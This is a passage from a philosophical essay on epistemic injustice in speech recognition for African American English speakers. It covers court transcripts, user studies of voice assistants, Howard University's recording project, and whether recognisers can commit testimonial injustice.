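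A certified transcript is different because a person vouches for it. The reporter's certificate is itself a kind of testimony, and a judge can believe it more than the evidence warrants. Suppose Ben disputes one sentence, and either he or the reporter must be right. If the judge rates Ben at 0.8 and the reporter at 0.95, the arithmetic is the same as for two contradictory witnesses, and the odds favour the reporter by 4.75 to 1. Now suppose the judge rates the reporter at 0.595, the proportion of whole sentences that the Philadelphia reporters got right:

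(0.595 × 0.2) : (0.405 × 0.8) = 0.119 : 0.324 ≈ 1 : 2.7

The odds now favour Ben. The figure for ordinary testimony is probably higher than 0.595, because the test sentences contained so much AAE grammar. But a judge who applies the certification rate to every speaker still gives the reporter too much credit when the speaker uses AAE.

This partly fits Medina's sense of excess. The reporter's authority comes from passing a test based mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges, and courts then extend that authority to everyone's speech. But a professional certificate isn't a social identity in the way race is, and Black reporters benefit from it too. The fit is clearer if a judge prefers the reporter's version because Ben's sounds uneducated.

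A court would give its Black reporters excess credibility, in Davis's sense, if it assigned them to AAE-speaking witnesses on the assumption that they must know the dialect. The Philadelphia results gave weak evidence that Black reporters understood the accents better, but they still struggled with the grammar, and some did not consider the dialect theirs. The court would be wrongly crediting them with knowledge because of their race, and would probably blame them when the transcripts were wrong.

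### Credibility excess for prosecution witnesses

Medina's sense of credibility excess fits best when the witness who is believed too much is on the other side. Gonzales Rose (2024), in *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice*, imagines a Black defendant charged with battery who says he acted in self-defence. A white police officer testifies that the defendant threw the first punch. A juror who associates Black people with violence will believe the defendant too little. The same bias is likely to make the juror believe the officer too much, and both mistakes make a conviction more likely.

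She calls the second effect "transferred epistemic harm", because the officer receives the undue trust while the defendant suffers the harm. She therefore proposes widening the definition of testimonial injustice to cover any case where prejudice about identity leads a hearer to give a speaker too much or too little credibility, and this harms either that speaker or the person on the other side as a knower.

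Gonzales Rose argues that jurors often feel they have to believe one witness over the other, even though the law doesn't require it. She acknowledges that a juror could believe both equally, which would leave a reasonable doubt about the defendant's guilt and should lead to an acquittal. That possibility makes the officer's credibility excess more serious, because undue trust in the officer may be enough to remove the doubt.

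The argument also applies to transcripts made by police officers. Harrington reports a case in which police thought that two people on a recording were discussing weights of drugs. An expert established that they were talking about how much they could lift at the gym. If the officer's transcript had gone before a jury, jurors who trusted the officer could have taken an innocent conversation as evidence of a crime. Under Gonzales Rose's definition, this would be a testimonial injustice if the trust came from prejudice about someone's identity, but not if it came only from respect for police expertise. Jurors may find it hard to separate the two.

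Her definition doesn't cover a juror who trusts a recogniser's transcript only because computers seem objective, since that juror hasn't given any speaker too much credibility or acted on prejudice about identity. It could cover jurors who find a well-transcribed prosecution witness more reliable than an AAE-speaking defendant, if they take the defendant's garbled transcript as a sign of what people like him are like.

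The Zimmerman trial reverses the usual positions, because it was the prosecution's witness who lost credibility. In a footnote, Gonzales Rose cites the legal scholar Bennett Capers's view that Jeantel's race and racialised characteristics counted against her, while Zimmerman's race and his use of dominant racial narratives added to his credibility. On this account, the defendant received credibility excess, in Medina's sense, and the harm fell on both the witness and the dead boy, whose side of the story she was the last person able to tell.

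### Comparing machines with the people they would replace

A court administrator could reasonably reply that human transcripts of AAE are bad too, so a court should reject a recogniser for its mistakes only if people would make fewer or less serious ones. That is the right comparison for deciding what to buy, and recognisers now fare better in it than they once did. The Philadelphia reporters got about 17 per cent of words wrong, while the 12 recognisers that Beck and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged 10.1 per cent on customer-service calls in AAE.

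These figures don't show that machines are now better, because the calls were ordinary conversation, whereas Jones and colleagues chose sentences to test AAE grammar. Recognisers are especially weak on that grammar, as Martin and Tang found with habitual *be*. A fair test would give people and current recognisers the same courtroom recordings and count errors that change who did what separately from those that don't matter.

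It would also have to test transcription as courts do it. In Ohio the choice is between a person's transcript and a machine's draft that a person has checked, and the draft may prime the checker to keep errors they would never have made alone. Unlike a recogniser, a human reporter can ask a witness to repeat something, though this advantage is smaller if courts discourage reporters from asking. Human reporters also vary in skill, and one white reporter in Philadelphia understood stressed *been* every time, whereas many courts using the same recogniser could all make the same mistake.

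A speech recogniser needs a recording, which gives a misquoted speaker like Ben better evidence than his own word when he challenges the transcript. North Dakota's proposal to record every proceeding could therefore help AAE speakers whether people or machines write the transcripts. But a judge who reads the disputed sentence before listening may hear the words on the page. Harrington thinks judges are as vulnerable to priming as jurors, and recommends having independent transcribers check the recording without seeing anyone else's version. For AAE, the transcribers would also need to know the dialect.

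## What dialect speakers do to be understood, and what they are asked to supply

A witness may not learn of a transcription error until a lawyer reads it out months later, but someone talking to a voice assistant usually notices an error at once and can repeat the request, rephrase it or give up. Researchers have started asking dialect speakers how often they do these things and how they feel about it. Companies and universities also want recordings of dialect speakers' ordinary speech to train better recognisers.

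### Four communities and their voice assistants

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 people between July 2023 and August 2025. The participants were mostly African Americans in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi and Louisiana, Hispanic and Black Caribbean speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. They could answer in an interview or online. The questionnaire had tick-box questions about what they did when a system failed, and open questions about what had happened and how they felt.

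| | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 86 | 61 | 43 | 25 |
| Reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion | 44% | 52% | 63% | 72% |
| Repeat themselves | 87% | 75% | 84% | 84% |
| Slow down | not asked | 69% | 72% | 76% |
| Change words or phrases | not asked | 54% | 60% | 72% |
| Imitate the assistant | 16% | 26% | 47% | 28% |
| Stop using the technology | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% |

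The Atlanta questionnaire, an earlier version, had a single option for changing one's speech or code-switching (moving between dialects or languages to suit the listener), and 58 per cent chose it. A Gulf Coast participant said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it."

Liang and Wassink call the last row complete discontinuation, but everyone in the study reported using voice technology regularly. The option came from a list of things people do when a system fails, so many of those who ticked it may have meant that they gave up on a particular request or on one device.

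The percentages can't be generalised to the participants' communities, because the researchers found people through flyers, adverts and word of mouth. In Atlanta they recruited partly at a conference of Black engineers, and in Miami Beach they recruited at one university. Of the 494 people they recruited, they kept the 215 who met the criteria and nearly finished the questionnaire. Dialect also may not explain all the trouble. One of the Tucson participants spoke Navajo as a first language, so a recogniser might have struggled with a second-language accent.

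*Toward Equitable Speech Recognition* (Liang, 2026), a University of Washington doctoral dissertation, includes the same survey, so it isn't independent evidence. Liang argues that error rates leave out the effort people make to get a good result. Suppose Ben asks for directions in AAE, isn't understood, and tries again in careful standard English. If the assistant transcribes the second request correctly, that request has a word error rate of zero, even though Ben had to change how he talks.

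### How much of this everyone does

Earlier studies found the same behaviour. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African Americans keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke to get better results. But the researchers had picked these participants from 1,865 survey respondents partly because the participants already believed that their way of speaking caused errors.

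Mengesha and colleagues describe 28 participants as modifying their dialect, but the question asked about any change in how they talked, which could include just slowing down. When the researchers asked whether they had to change how they talked because the technology didn't understand people of their race, 15 of 28 agreed and 9 disagreed.

*It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022) studied 30 Black older adults in lower-income areas who used a Google Home speaker to look up health information. (This is Christina Harrington, not the linguist who gave evidence on police transcripts.) Participants felt they had to code-switch for the device. Misunderstandings could matter more in a health search than in a request for a song.

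None of these studies had a comparison group of Mainstream US English speakers, and people in general talk differently to machines. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* reports that both age groups drew out their words and raised their pitch when speaking to a smart speaker rather than a person. So it's hard to say how much of the repeating and slowing down in Liang and Wassink's survey is due to dialect.

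Someone who slows down for Alexa still speaks their own dialect, but Ben may have to give up his to use a "white voice". The surveys don't show how many people change dialect, because their questions mostly don't separate this from other changes in speech. A study could record the same people talking to a friend and to an assistant, then count the AAE features in each conversation.

### Blaming oneself

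Liang and Wassink report that many participants blamed themselves even though they knew the system was at fault. One person in Tucson always wondered "what am I doing wrong", but said in the same answer that "it's really not your fault". Someone in Atlanta wrote about feeling inadequate "speaking my own first language".

The researchers didn't count how many participants blamed themselves. They say that Gulf Coast participants did so the most, but their quotations illustrating self-blame come from Tucson and Atlanta. In Mengesha and colleagues' study, only 5 of 30 participants attributed errors to the way they had spoken, and most blamed the technology. Some speakers do blame themselves, which can be painful, but this may not be the usual reaction.

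People who decide they speak badly because a request failed are trusting the machine too much as a judge of English and themselves too little. This resembles a self-inflicted credibility deficit, though it concerns how well they speak rather than whether they tell the truth. It does not directly give any other speaker more credibility.

A participant in Miami Beach described using a "non-Miami accent" on the telephone as how "normal people talk", which comes closer to Medina's sense of excess. If standard speakers set the level for normal speech, everyone else falls below it by comparison. Davis's sense doesn't fit, because voice assistants don't treat dialect speakers as having special knowledge.

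### Time lost to corrections

Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, call the extra time some speakers spend correcting errors "temporal taxation". They estimate that an AAE speaker might lose two or three minutes on a five-minute customer-service call. Someone with 20 voice interactions a day might lose 30 to 45 minutes a day, or more than 180 hours a year.

Nobody measured these times. The estimate for the call assumes that each error takes 10 to 15 seconds of noticing, repeating and checking, which implies about 12 extra errors. The annual figure requires losing 45 minutes on each of about 240 working days, or 30 minutes every day of the year.

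Twelve extra errors may be too few or too many. A caller who talks for half of a five-minute call says perhaps 375 words. Koenecke and colleagues found a gap of 16 errors per hundred words in 2020, which would mean 60 extra errors in such a call. Correcting them all would take at least ten minutes, twice the length of the call, so people must let most errors go. Beck and colleagues found a gap of 3 per hundred on customer-service calls in 2026, which would mean about 11 extra errors. That is close to the twelve implied by the lost time, but callers would still have to correct every error to lose that much.

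Choi and Choi suggest a better measure, the time people take to complete a task. If one person orders a pizza by voice in 30 seconds and another needs three minutes, an ordinary success rate would be the same for both because both succeeded. A developer could easily time this for speakers of different dialects.

### Whether changing one's accent is testimonial smothering

The philosopher Kristie Dotson uses the term "testimonial smothering" for a related way of adapting to a listener, in which a speaker cuts her testimony down to what her hearers have shown they can take in. *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (Dotson 2011) includes this in a wider account of how hearers fail speakers through "pernicious ignorance", roughly ignorance that harms the speaker.

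*Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* applies the idea to patients who don't tell clinicians about abuse at home. A patient may keep quiet because she expects a credibility deficit, but none shows up in the conversation because she has said nothing for the clinician to disbelieve.

Ben doesn't obviously do this when he changes his accent. If he dictates "I'm usually in my office by 7:30" instead of "I be in my office by 7:30", he changes the grammar but keeps the message. Putting on a white voice to ask for a song also leaves the message the same. A request isn't testimony anyway, since nobody has to believe it. Ben may resent having to change how he speaks, and with good reason, but he hasn't withheld anything he knows.

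Smothering is a more plausible description when people leave things out. A Gulf Coast participant told Liang and Wassink that Siri called the wrong person when asked for friends whose names had Black cultural roots, and had trouble with song titles in slang. Anyone who stops using those names with Siri has limited their speech to what the device can handle. Choi and Choi imagine a caller who would naturally explain a billing mistake as a story, but gives only a few keywords such as "bill", "wrong" and "January". A complaint is testimony, and an employee who later reads the keywords will not see the details that might have made it convincing.

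The caller's reason for cutting the story short also fits Dotson's account fairly well, if we attribute the ignorance to the company rather than the machine. Developers could have known since at least 2020 that their systems made more errors on Black speakers. A company that puts such a system between itself and its customers makes itself harder for some of them to talk to.

Shortening or abandoning an account because the recogniser will not transcribe it correctly can be smothering, but changing accent alone is not. The user studies can't show how common this smothering is. In the three places where Liang and Wassink offered the option, 60 per cent of participants said they changed their words or phrases, which could mean choosing a synonym or dropping the subject. In a diary study, researchers could ask people what they had wanted to say but decided not to.

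### Project Elevate Black Voices

When people adapt, they also make the problem harder to fix, because a company that trains its recogniser on customers' requests will mostly collect speech that customers have altered for the machine. Heldreth writes in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (2023) that Google's product data rarely contains natural AAE for this reason. Heldreth, a Google researcher who co-wrote the 2021 diary study, announced that Google would pay for Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., to make new recordings.

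According to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025), more than 530 African Americans in 32 states took part in a project at Howard. For three weeks, they answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" and received up to $599 each. Lucretia Williams, who led the project, suspected that transcription software was the reason interviewers' quotations of her sometimes dropped an "-ed" from a word.

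The project produced about 600 hours of speech, a little over an hour per person. At the top rate, participants were paid about $530 per hour of audio, although the task presumably took them longer than the recordings last. By comparison, HBCU Connect's *Get Paid $50 to Lend Your Voice* advertised a recording task for DataForce, part of the company TransPerfect, that paid $50 for about an hour's work.

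Howard University owns the recordings and decides who may use them, while Google has a licence to use them commercially. At release, only Google and historically Black colleges and universities had access, and the colleges had to apply for it. Howard said it would consider other organisations later, giving priority to those whose work fitted the project's values. The data from the 2021 diary study, by contrast, were confidential and belonged to Google.

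Howard University's announcement has a headline about enhancing recognition of AAE, but gives no error rates from before or after. Washingtonian says only that Google will use the recordings to improve its products. Swain and colleagues' results with other accents suggest that recognition is likely to improve if Google trains on them, but the size of any gain for AAE speakers is unknown.

### Who runs a recording project

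Universities and local groups have led recording projects elsewhere too. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), the paper on Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, describes several that the company supported. One is African Next Voices, which aims to record tens of thousands of hours in up to 20 African languages. Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria lead the project, which the Gates Foundation also supports. Another created collections for 11 African languages, including Igala and Urhobo.

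In these projects, as at Howard, outsiders provide the money and people closer to the speakers organise the work. This may produce better recordings and attract more willing participants, but the organisers do not necessarily control what happens to the recordings afterwards. Howard both runs its collection and controls it. But because the university owns the recordings, not the speakers, it would be more accurate to call the project institution-controlled than community-controlled.

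Research on recognisers has paid little attention to this kind of question. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on bias and fairness in speech technology for AAE and similar varieties, of which 31 came from machine learning and language processing, 11 from research on how people use computers, and only 2 from linguistics. They found a growing number of technical remedies but a serious lack of work on governance, meaning who makes decisions and who answers for them. They want the communities concerned to have a say at every stage, from choosing what to record to testing the finished system.

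### Whether any Black speaker would do

Recording projects seek out marginalised speakers for something other people can't supply, so these projects are a natural place to look for credibility excess in Davis's sense. Davis doesn't discuss speech recording, and none of the studies and announcements described here applies her argument to it.

Davis mainly objects that hearers treat members of a group as interchangeable. She adds that someone invited only as "a woman" or "a person of colour" is still excluded as an individual, even while doing the work.

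The DataForce advert comes close to this. It was open to adults who identified as African American or African, spoke fluent English and had a reasonably recent smartphone, but it listed no requirement about dialect. A recent immigrant from Lagos would have qualified, and so would an African American who had grown up speaking only standard English. If the company wanted AAE, it was using race in place of evidence about how people talk.

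Howard also recruited African Americans, but it wanted to capture the differences between their regional dialects, which assumes that they don't all sound alike. Any sample treats people as replaceable to some extent, because another speaker of the same age from the same town might have served equally well. Few people find this insulting in a survey of voters.

It is also doubtful that being recorded involves excess credibility. When Ben talks about his hobbies, he provides evidence of how he speaks, even if he is not an expert on AAE and the engineers don't believe what he says. This looks more like what Fricker calls objectification. But Fricker objects to treating someone who was trying to tell you something as a mere source of information, and Ben has agreed to be one for an hour.

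Credibility matters when a project relies on someone's judgment about the dialect. Washingtonian mentions that a Black-owned company transcribed Howard's recordings, but the project doesn't seem to have relied on race alone. Heldreth describes specialists in AAE at Howard working closely with the transcription companies, and one of those specialists, David Green, stressed the need for guides to the nuances of Black speech. If Howard had chosen the company simply by assuming that Black transcribers know AAE, it would have made the same mistake as a court that assigned Black reporters to AAE-speaking witnesses for that reason.

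### Asking for a dialect

Davis uses the term "compulsory representation" for cases where people can take part only if they supply something distinctive. Howard's project carries some risk of this because it depends on people dropping the voice they have learned to use with machines. Green told Heldreth that AAE isn't something people always want to share, and talked about helping participants bring out different regional dialects. A participant who normally speaks close to standard English, at least with strangers, could feel that they weren't giving the researchers what they wanted. If they exaggerated their dialect to compensate, the recordings would also be less useful.

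Still, answering a question about hobbies requires much less than answering the professor's question in Davis's seminar example, because a person can explain why they like fishing without speaking for a group.

Davis also observes that in nearly all her cases, hearers assume they have a right to the information. She borrows Narayan's point that people in this position are expected to speak out while nobody speaks to them. Howard's team tried to avoid this by holding events in several cities, with Black panellists who lived and worked there, before inviting anyone to record. Williams wanted people to be able to ask "uncomfortable questions regarding data privacy".

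### Consent, pay and bargaining power

One could reply to Davis that nobody forced these people to take part. Luzzi summarises Davis's cases as ones where someone has to speak for their group "against their will", and paid volunteers don't fit that description. Davis grants that some people willingly take on representative roles and even seek them out. They may want the status, hope to dispel stereotypes, or feel they owe it to their institution.

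Many dialect speakers seem willing to provide voice samples to improve recognition. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 76 per cent said they would, and another 18 per cent said they might. Recognition errors had left one Atlanta participant feeling "embarrassed, sad, and defeated", but the participant still offered to help: "I just want the device to work for people like me."

The same person also expected to be paid. People can consent to an unfair arrangement. On Davis's account, they can be exploited if they give too much, get too little, or agree from a weak bargaining position or under unjust conditions. AAE speakers whose devices don't understand them are in a weak position, because refusing to record leaves them with the same devices. In the survey, 63 per cent were also willing to pay for better recognition. Some of them would presumably supply the recordings and then buy the improved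 product, while standard speakers already had one that worked for them.

By this standard, $50 for an hour at home is an offer each person can accept or refuse, but probably can't negotiate. Howard's participants seem to have done better, though we can't judge how fair their pay was without knowing how long the work took or how much the recordings are worth to Google. Williams told Washingtonian that researchers often get more out of such projects than the participants do. A company with a commercial licence could get even more.

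Howard's ownership is the best answer to the worry about bargaining power. A university with 600 hours of speech can set conditions and turn companies away, which no single participant could do. Howard's ownership also changes the setting in which people contribute, as Davis recommends. Google could still repeat the problem Davis describes, this time with an institution as the spokesperson, if it treated Howard as the voice of all Black Americans. But Howard has specialists in AAE, which gives Google good evidence of its knowledge, and trusting Howard in proportion to that evidence is not a credibility excess.

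Paid, voluntary recording under Howard's terms therefore avoids most of Davis's criticism, more clearly than the DataForce task does. But under the terms at release, Google was the only technology company that could use the recordings, and researchers outside historically Black institutions couldn't use them to test anyone's recogniser. Because Apple isn't allowed to use the recordings, they don't help the Gulf Coast participant who puts on a white voice for Siri.

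## Whether a speech recogniser can commit testimonial injustice

Testimonial injustice, as Fricker defined it in 2007, requires a hearer who judges a speaker's credibility out of prejudice. A speech recogniser only selects the words that someone probably said. When Siri rings the wrong person, or a recogniser turns "I be in my office" into "I'll be in my office", the software gets the words wrong without judging whether the speaker is credible. If this objection to calling recognition errors testimonial injustice is right, unequal error rates may still be unfair, but we need another name for what is wrong with them.

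### What a prejudiced hearer does

Crawford (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, explains that for Fricker, a stereotype is prejudicial because of how the hearer holds it, not because of its content. The hearer would keep believing it despite evidence against it, often because of an attachment to its being true, which Fricker calls an affective investment.

A recogniser has no such attachment. Like a prejudiced hearer, it may repeat a mistake however often Ben corrects it, but only because nobody has retrained it.

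The speakers in Fricker's examples are audible. Colleagues ignore a young woman's good suggestion at a business meeting, and a white police officer doubts a Black driver who says that he owns his expensive car. But in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker also describes someone who "speaks but is not heard because of their accent". That phrase could also describe a failed voice command, so it can make testimonial injustice and speech recognition errors look more alike than they are.

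Crawford adds that hearers who discover their own prejudice regret missing a fact but also feel that they treated the speaker unfairly, which implies that they owed the speaker something. A recogniser can't owe Ben a fair hearing, though the people who built it or rely on it might. The objection therefore seems right about the machine on its own, and the replies to it have to concern those people.

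### The people who rely on the output

Choi and Choi point out that a recogniser's output usually feeds into a later decision. In their example, a hiring tool transcribes video interviews, and an applicant with a strong regional accent gets a transcript full of errors. The transcript works as a "hidden mark" against the applicant, even though the tool doesn't label them inferior. On this reply, the hearer is the employer who reads the transcript.

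Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, argue that testimonial injustice involving algorithms requires a credibility excess for the algorithm, because people believe its output over the person it discredits. They focus mainly on systems that generate their own statements. In one of their examples, ChatGPT repeated the false claim that parents of children killed in the Parkland school shooting were paid actors. A reader can see that this claim contradicts the parents, but a faulty transcript of Ben appears to be his own account, so its reader sees no conflict.

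The employer may therefore underrate Ben without being prejudiced. Fricker would probably call that an innocent error, like the ethicist's mistake about the acquaintance in a medical department.

Ishani Maitra, whose view of prejudice Davis follows, doubts that such errors are always innocent. In *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice* (2010), she compares two people who look shifty but are telling the truth, a man explaining to a neighbour why he missed a lunch appointment and a woman reporting a rape to the police. Even if people who look shifty usually are lying, a police officer who dismisses the woman without checking further seems to wrong her in a way that a neighbour who dismisses the man does not. A hearer's obligations depend partly on the relationship and on what is at stake. Maitra also thinks we have no general duty to judge correctly every stranger whose opinions reach us, even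 when prejudice affects our judgement.

By this standard, a judge who relies on a machine transcript has a duty to check it, but someone skimming the captions on a stranger's video does not. An employer is somewhere in between. In another of Maitra's examples, Simon lives in a segregated society where schools teach most Black people very little arithmetic. He relies on that accurate generalisation when he refuses to believe that Arthur, a self-taught Black applicant, can do a bookkeeping job. Simon isn't personally prejudiced in Fricker's sense, but Arthur suffers the same harms as the people in her central cases, and Maitra is inclined to say that Arthur suffers testimonial injustice.

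An employer who rejects Ben because of a usually reliable transcript is in much the same position as Simon. But Simon understood Arthur and didn't believe him, whereas Ben's answers never reached the employer. Ben is disbelieved only if he says "That isn't what I said" and the employer believes the transcript instead. So this reply works best for disputes over a transcript, particularly when the reader had a duty to listen to the recording. It doesn't cover dictation or voice assistants, where often only the speaker reads the output.

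### Prejudice without hostility

Another reply is that training a recogniser involves prejudice, even if nobody intended it. This reply draws on Maitra's criticism of Fricker's definition of prejudice. Fricker first describes a prejudice as a judgement made "without proper regard to the evidence", but her formal definition covers only resistance to counter-evidence. Maitra describes two men who seem prejudiced even though they would give up their stereotypes if they met counter-evidence.

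David thinks that Black people are lazy because many of the Black residents in his building are unemployed and don't seem to be looking for work. He could easily find evidence against this by meeting other Black neighbours, but he avoids them because he doesn't much like Black people. Paul has lived all his life in a small, isolated community and generalises from the handful of women he has known to conclude that women can't think abstractly.

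Maitra's account still gives hostility a role. She blames David because dislike kept him from the evidence, and says Paul is culpable if dislike or disrespect for women led him to judge too quickly. Davis requires less ill will, since the bad affective investment can be an inability or unwillingness to see members of a group as individuals, as with the students who want help with algebra. Crawford also doubts that prejudice has to involve hatred or contempt, since loyalty to one's own group and fear of change often seem to motivate racism.

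Like Paul, who knew few women, a recogniser trained mostly on standard English has learned from a narrow sample. But Paul could have noticed how few women he knew, whereas developers chose the recogniser's recordings. The developers are more like David, because they could have obtained evidence about AAE. OpenAI tested Whisper on the CORAAL interviews, and other developers could have done the same.

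Whether testing only standard speech is prejudiced depends partly on the developer's reasons. David was avoiding people he disliked, but a developer may simply have used the same benchmarks as everyone else, or wanted to save money. Maitra says that not every failure to gather available evidence is culpable. Davis's broader condition doesn't quite fit either. The students in her example treat all Asian Americans as alike, while a developer who tests only standard speech treats all English speakers as alike, which overlooks AAE speakers but doesn't stereotype them.

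Another problem is that Paul reaches a conclusion about women's minds, whereas the developer hastily concludes that the software works on English. That isn't a judgement about whether AAE speakers are reliable, so careless developers may show something like prejudice without judging anyone's credibility. The employer does judge Ben's credibility, but isn't prejudiced.

### When the fault lies in an institution

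In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson accepts that individual hearers should try to be fair, but argues that we also need to consider how social systems gather and assess testimony. Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson*, explains the underlying distinction between transactional injustice, which happens in dealings between particular people, and structural injustice, which appears at the level of a society or an institution.

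In 2007 Fricker recognised that social power can operate without any particular person exercising it, but she still tied testimonial injustice to a hearer's prejudice. She has since moved towards Anderson's view. In her keynote abstract for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* conference, she describes an expanded conception of testimonial injustice that includes a structural kind, and credits it to Anderson. Maitra gives a reason for the change. Even Fricker's main examples depend partly on social structure, because the stereotypes that harmed Marge and Tom Robinson got their power from being so widely shared.

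Suppose a court buys a recogniser for its low average error rate. A clerk who has never heard of habitual *be* checks the draft transcript, the court's rules make the corrected version the official record, and an appeal judge reads it without hearing the recording. None of them distrusts Ben, but together they give his account less weight than the evidence warrants, because the court trains its staff and sets its standards around the English it considers correct. This seems to be the best case for saying that a recogniser can contribute to testimonial injustice, as one of the means by which the court commits it.

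Fricker argues in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* that citizens aren't free unless they get a fair hearing when they contest wrongful treatment, so police forces, juries and complaints panels need to guard against prejudice, as individuals do. Her main example is Duwayne Brooks, who was with his friend Stephen Lawrence when a white gang murdered Lawrence in London in 1993. Brooks was the chief witness, but the police treated him as part of the trouble and made little effort to find out what he had seen. Fricker calls this pre-emptive silencing and blames racial stereotyping by the officers. A complaints line that accepted only what its recogniser could transcribe might also lose a witness's account before anyone considered it, even if no prejudiced officer was involved.

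Anderson's remedy is to integrate the people and institutions engaged in inquiry. A court could apply this by including AAE speakers among those who choose the software and write the transcription rules. Crawford thinks that prejudiced hearers wrong speakers by responding in a way they couldn't justify to them, since a speaker could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Crawford applies this to individual hearers, but it extends naturally to courts and suggests a test for their rules. Ben could reasonably reject a rule that lets a transcript override his word without requiring anyone to listen to the court's recording.

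The structural account may become too broad. If every arrangement that leaves a group less well understood is a testimonial injustice, the term no longer has much to do with belief. In her original theory, Fricker tries to keep the injustice from being too easy to commit. Davis, following Dotson, replies that theorists who start from this worry may overlook real harms. Perrine (2023), in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, goes further and gives prejudice no essential role. That would remove half of the original objection, but the other half would remain, because a person or an institution still has to receive someone's testimony and decide what to make of it. Courts and complaints panels do this, but a music app doesn't.

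### Explanations that don't involve disbelief

*Varieties of testimonial injustice* points out that even Marge's case can be described without mentioning testimony, for example by saying that prejudice thwarted her ambitions or that Greenleaf failed to respect her. Whether a wrong should be described in terms of testimony is a more pressing question for recognisers, because most of their errors involve no testimony.

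Hermeneutical injustice, unlike disbelief, explains how a well-meaning typist can hear every sound in "they walking" and still write the wrong sentence. But it doesn't explain why a recogniser wrote "seven braids" for "second grade", since both are ordinary English phrases.

Kay and colleagues extend the idea to what they call access injustice, in which a system's bias or misrecognition obstructs some people's access to information. Their examples include the difficulty African Americans had with voice assistants in the 2021 diary study. This is a real disadvantage, particularly for someone looking up a health problem, but the person asking usually has all the concepts needed to understand the problem and the answer. Maitra notes that Fricker sets aside unfair distributions of goods such as education and information because they don't look distinctively epistemic. Much of access injustice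 seems to be an unfair distribution of this kind.

Choi and Choi prefer to call the problem disrespect. They distinguish neutral sorting, which any machine learning system does, from harmful discrimination. They would say that a persistent gap in accuracy, for example 95 per cent for standard dialects but only 70 per cent for AAE, signals that some voices are less worthy of recognition. They add Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice, in which a new harm builds on an older one. Some employers and teachers have long called AAE broken English, and a recogniser that fails its speakers adds to that harm.

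This explains why the same error can matter more for some people than for others. A recogniser may also do badly with someone who has a cold, but Choi and Choi observe that temporary changes of voice have no comparable history. Their account also covers voice commands and private dictation, where nobody's credibility is in question. It gives a reason to object when a company uses AAE speakers' recordings to improve a product that still works badly for them, which they call a form of extraction.

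The compounding part of the account is more convincing than the part about signals. In the 2026 test of customer-service calls, the average error rate was higher for British speakers than for AAE speakers. If a persistent gap were enough for disrespect, the recognisers would have disrespected British speakers more. The compounding part avoids this result, because a British accent doesn't usually do much harm to a job applicant in America. But applying it requires evidence about history and consequences, which error rates don't provide.

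The simplest explanation is unequal service. If two customers pay the same for a phone and its dictation works much better for one, the other has a complaint that doesn't depend on a theory of knowledge. This explanation covers mishearings and altered grammar equally well, and it makes the remedy fairly obvious. Choi and Choi compare it to wheelchair access, which a building should have from the start, before anyone asks. Regulators can also act on unequal service without settling what Fricker meant. New York City, for instance, requires audits of automated hiring tools.

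But unequal service can't explain why losing an argument over one's own words is a special kind of wrong. If a court refunded Ben for a bad transcript but still believed the transcript over him, it would have settled his complaint as a customer but not his more serious complaint, that he was disbelieved about what he said. Disrespect and compounding come closer because they take his history into account, but explaining his particular authority over his own words requires some account of testimony. Unequal service is enough to explain what is wrong when Siri can't find a song, and compounding explains why that may hurt more than an ordinary fault.

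### Trying to measure the deficit

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to put numbers on such harms. They object that audits of algorithms mostly compare error rates, which were never meant to capture goods such as credibility. Their basic measure is the gap between an ideal condition *I*\* and the actual one *I*:

Δ = |*I*\* − *I*|

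To avoid testimonial injustice, a hearer would ideally give a speaker credibility, *c*, that matches the speaker's reliability, *r*. The deficit is |*r* − *c*|. If a speaker is right 80 per cent of the time but the hearer rates their credibility at 0.65, the deficit is 0.15.

The vertical bars discard the direction of the mistake, so the gap was also 0.15 when the hearer overrated Anna at 0.95. Quaresmini and colleagues define testimonial injustice as *c* being lower than *r* and leave a full treatment of excess to future work, though they say that excess can cause deficits on platforms where attention is scarce, which is close to Medina's view. A simple improvement would be to report *c* − *r*, which would give +0.15 for Anna and −0.15 for the underrated speaker.

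Even that would give Ben a deficit of zero, because the hearer rated him correctly. The hearer's belief in his statement was about 0.17 when the evidence supported 0.5, so measuring belief instead gives a deficit of about 0.33. An auditor would have to choose between measuring the hearer's rating of Ben and the hearer's belief in what he said.

Quaresmini and colleagues then summarise how such quantities are spread across people, using indices that economists developed for income. One is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises as a few people get more of the total. When we apply it to speech recognition, the same data give different results depending on whether we count errors or words without errors. If we take the 2020 average word error rates (WERs) of 0.35 and 0.19 for two equally large groups, and ignore differences within each group, the index is about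 0.15. If we use the share of words without errors instead (0.65 and 0.81), it is about 0.05, so inequality looks about three times as large when we count errors. The second version can also fail because the index doesn't allow negative quantities, and a WER above 100 per cent gives a negative share.

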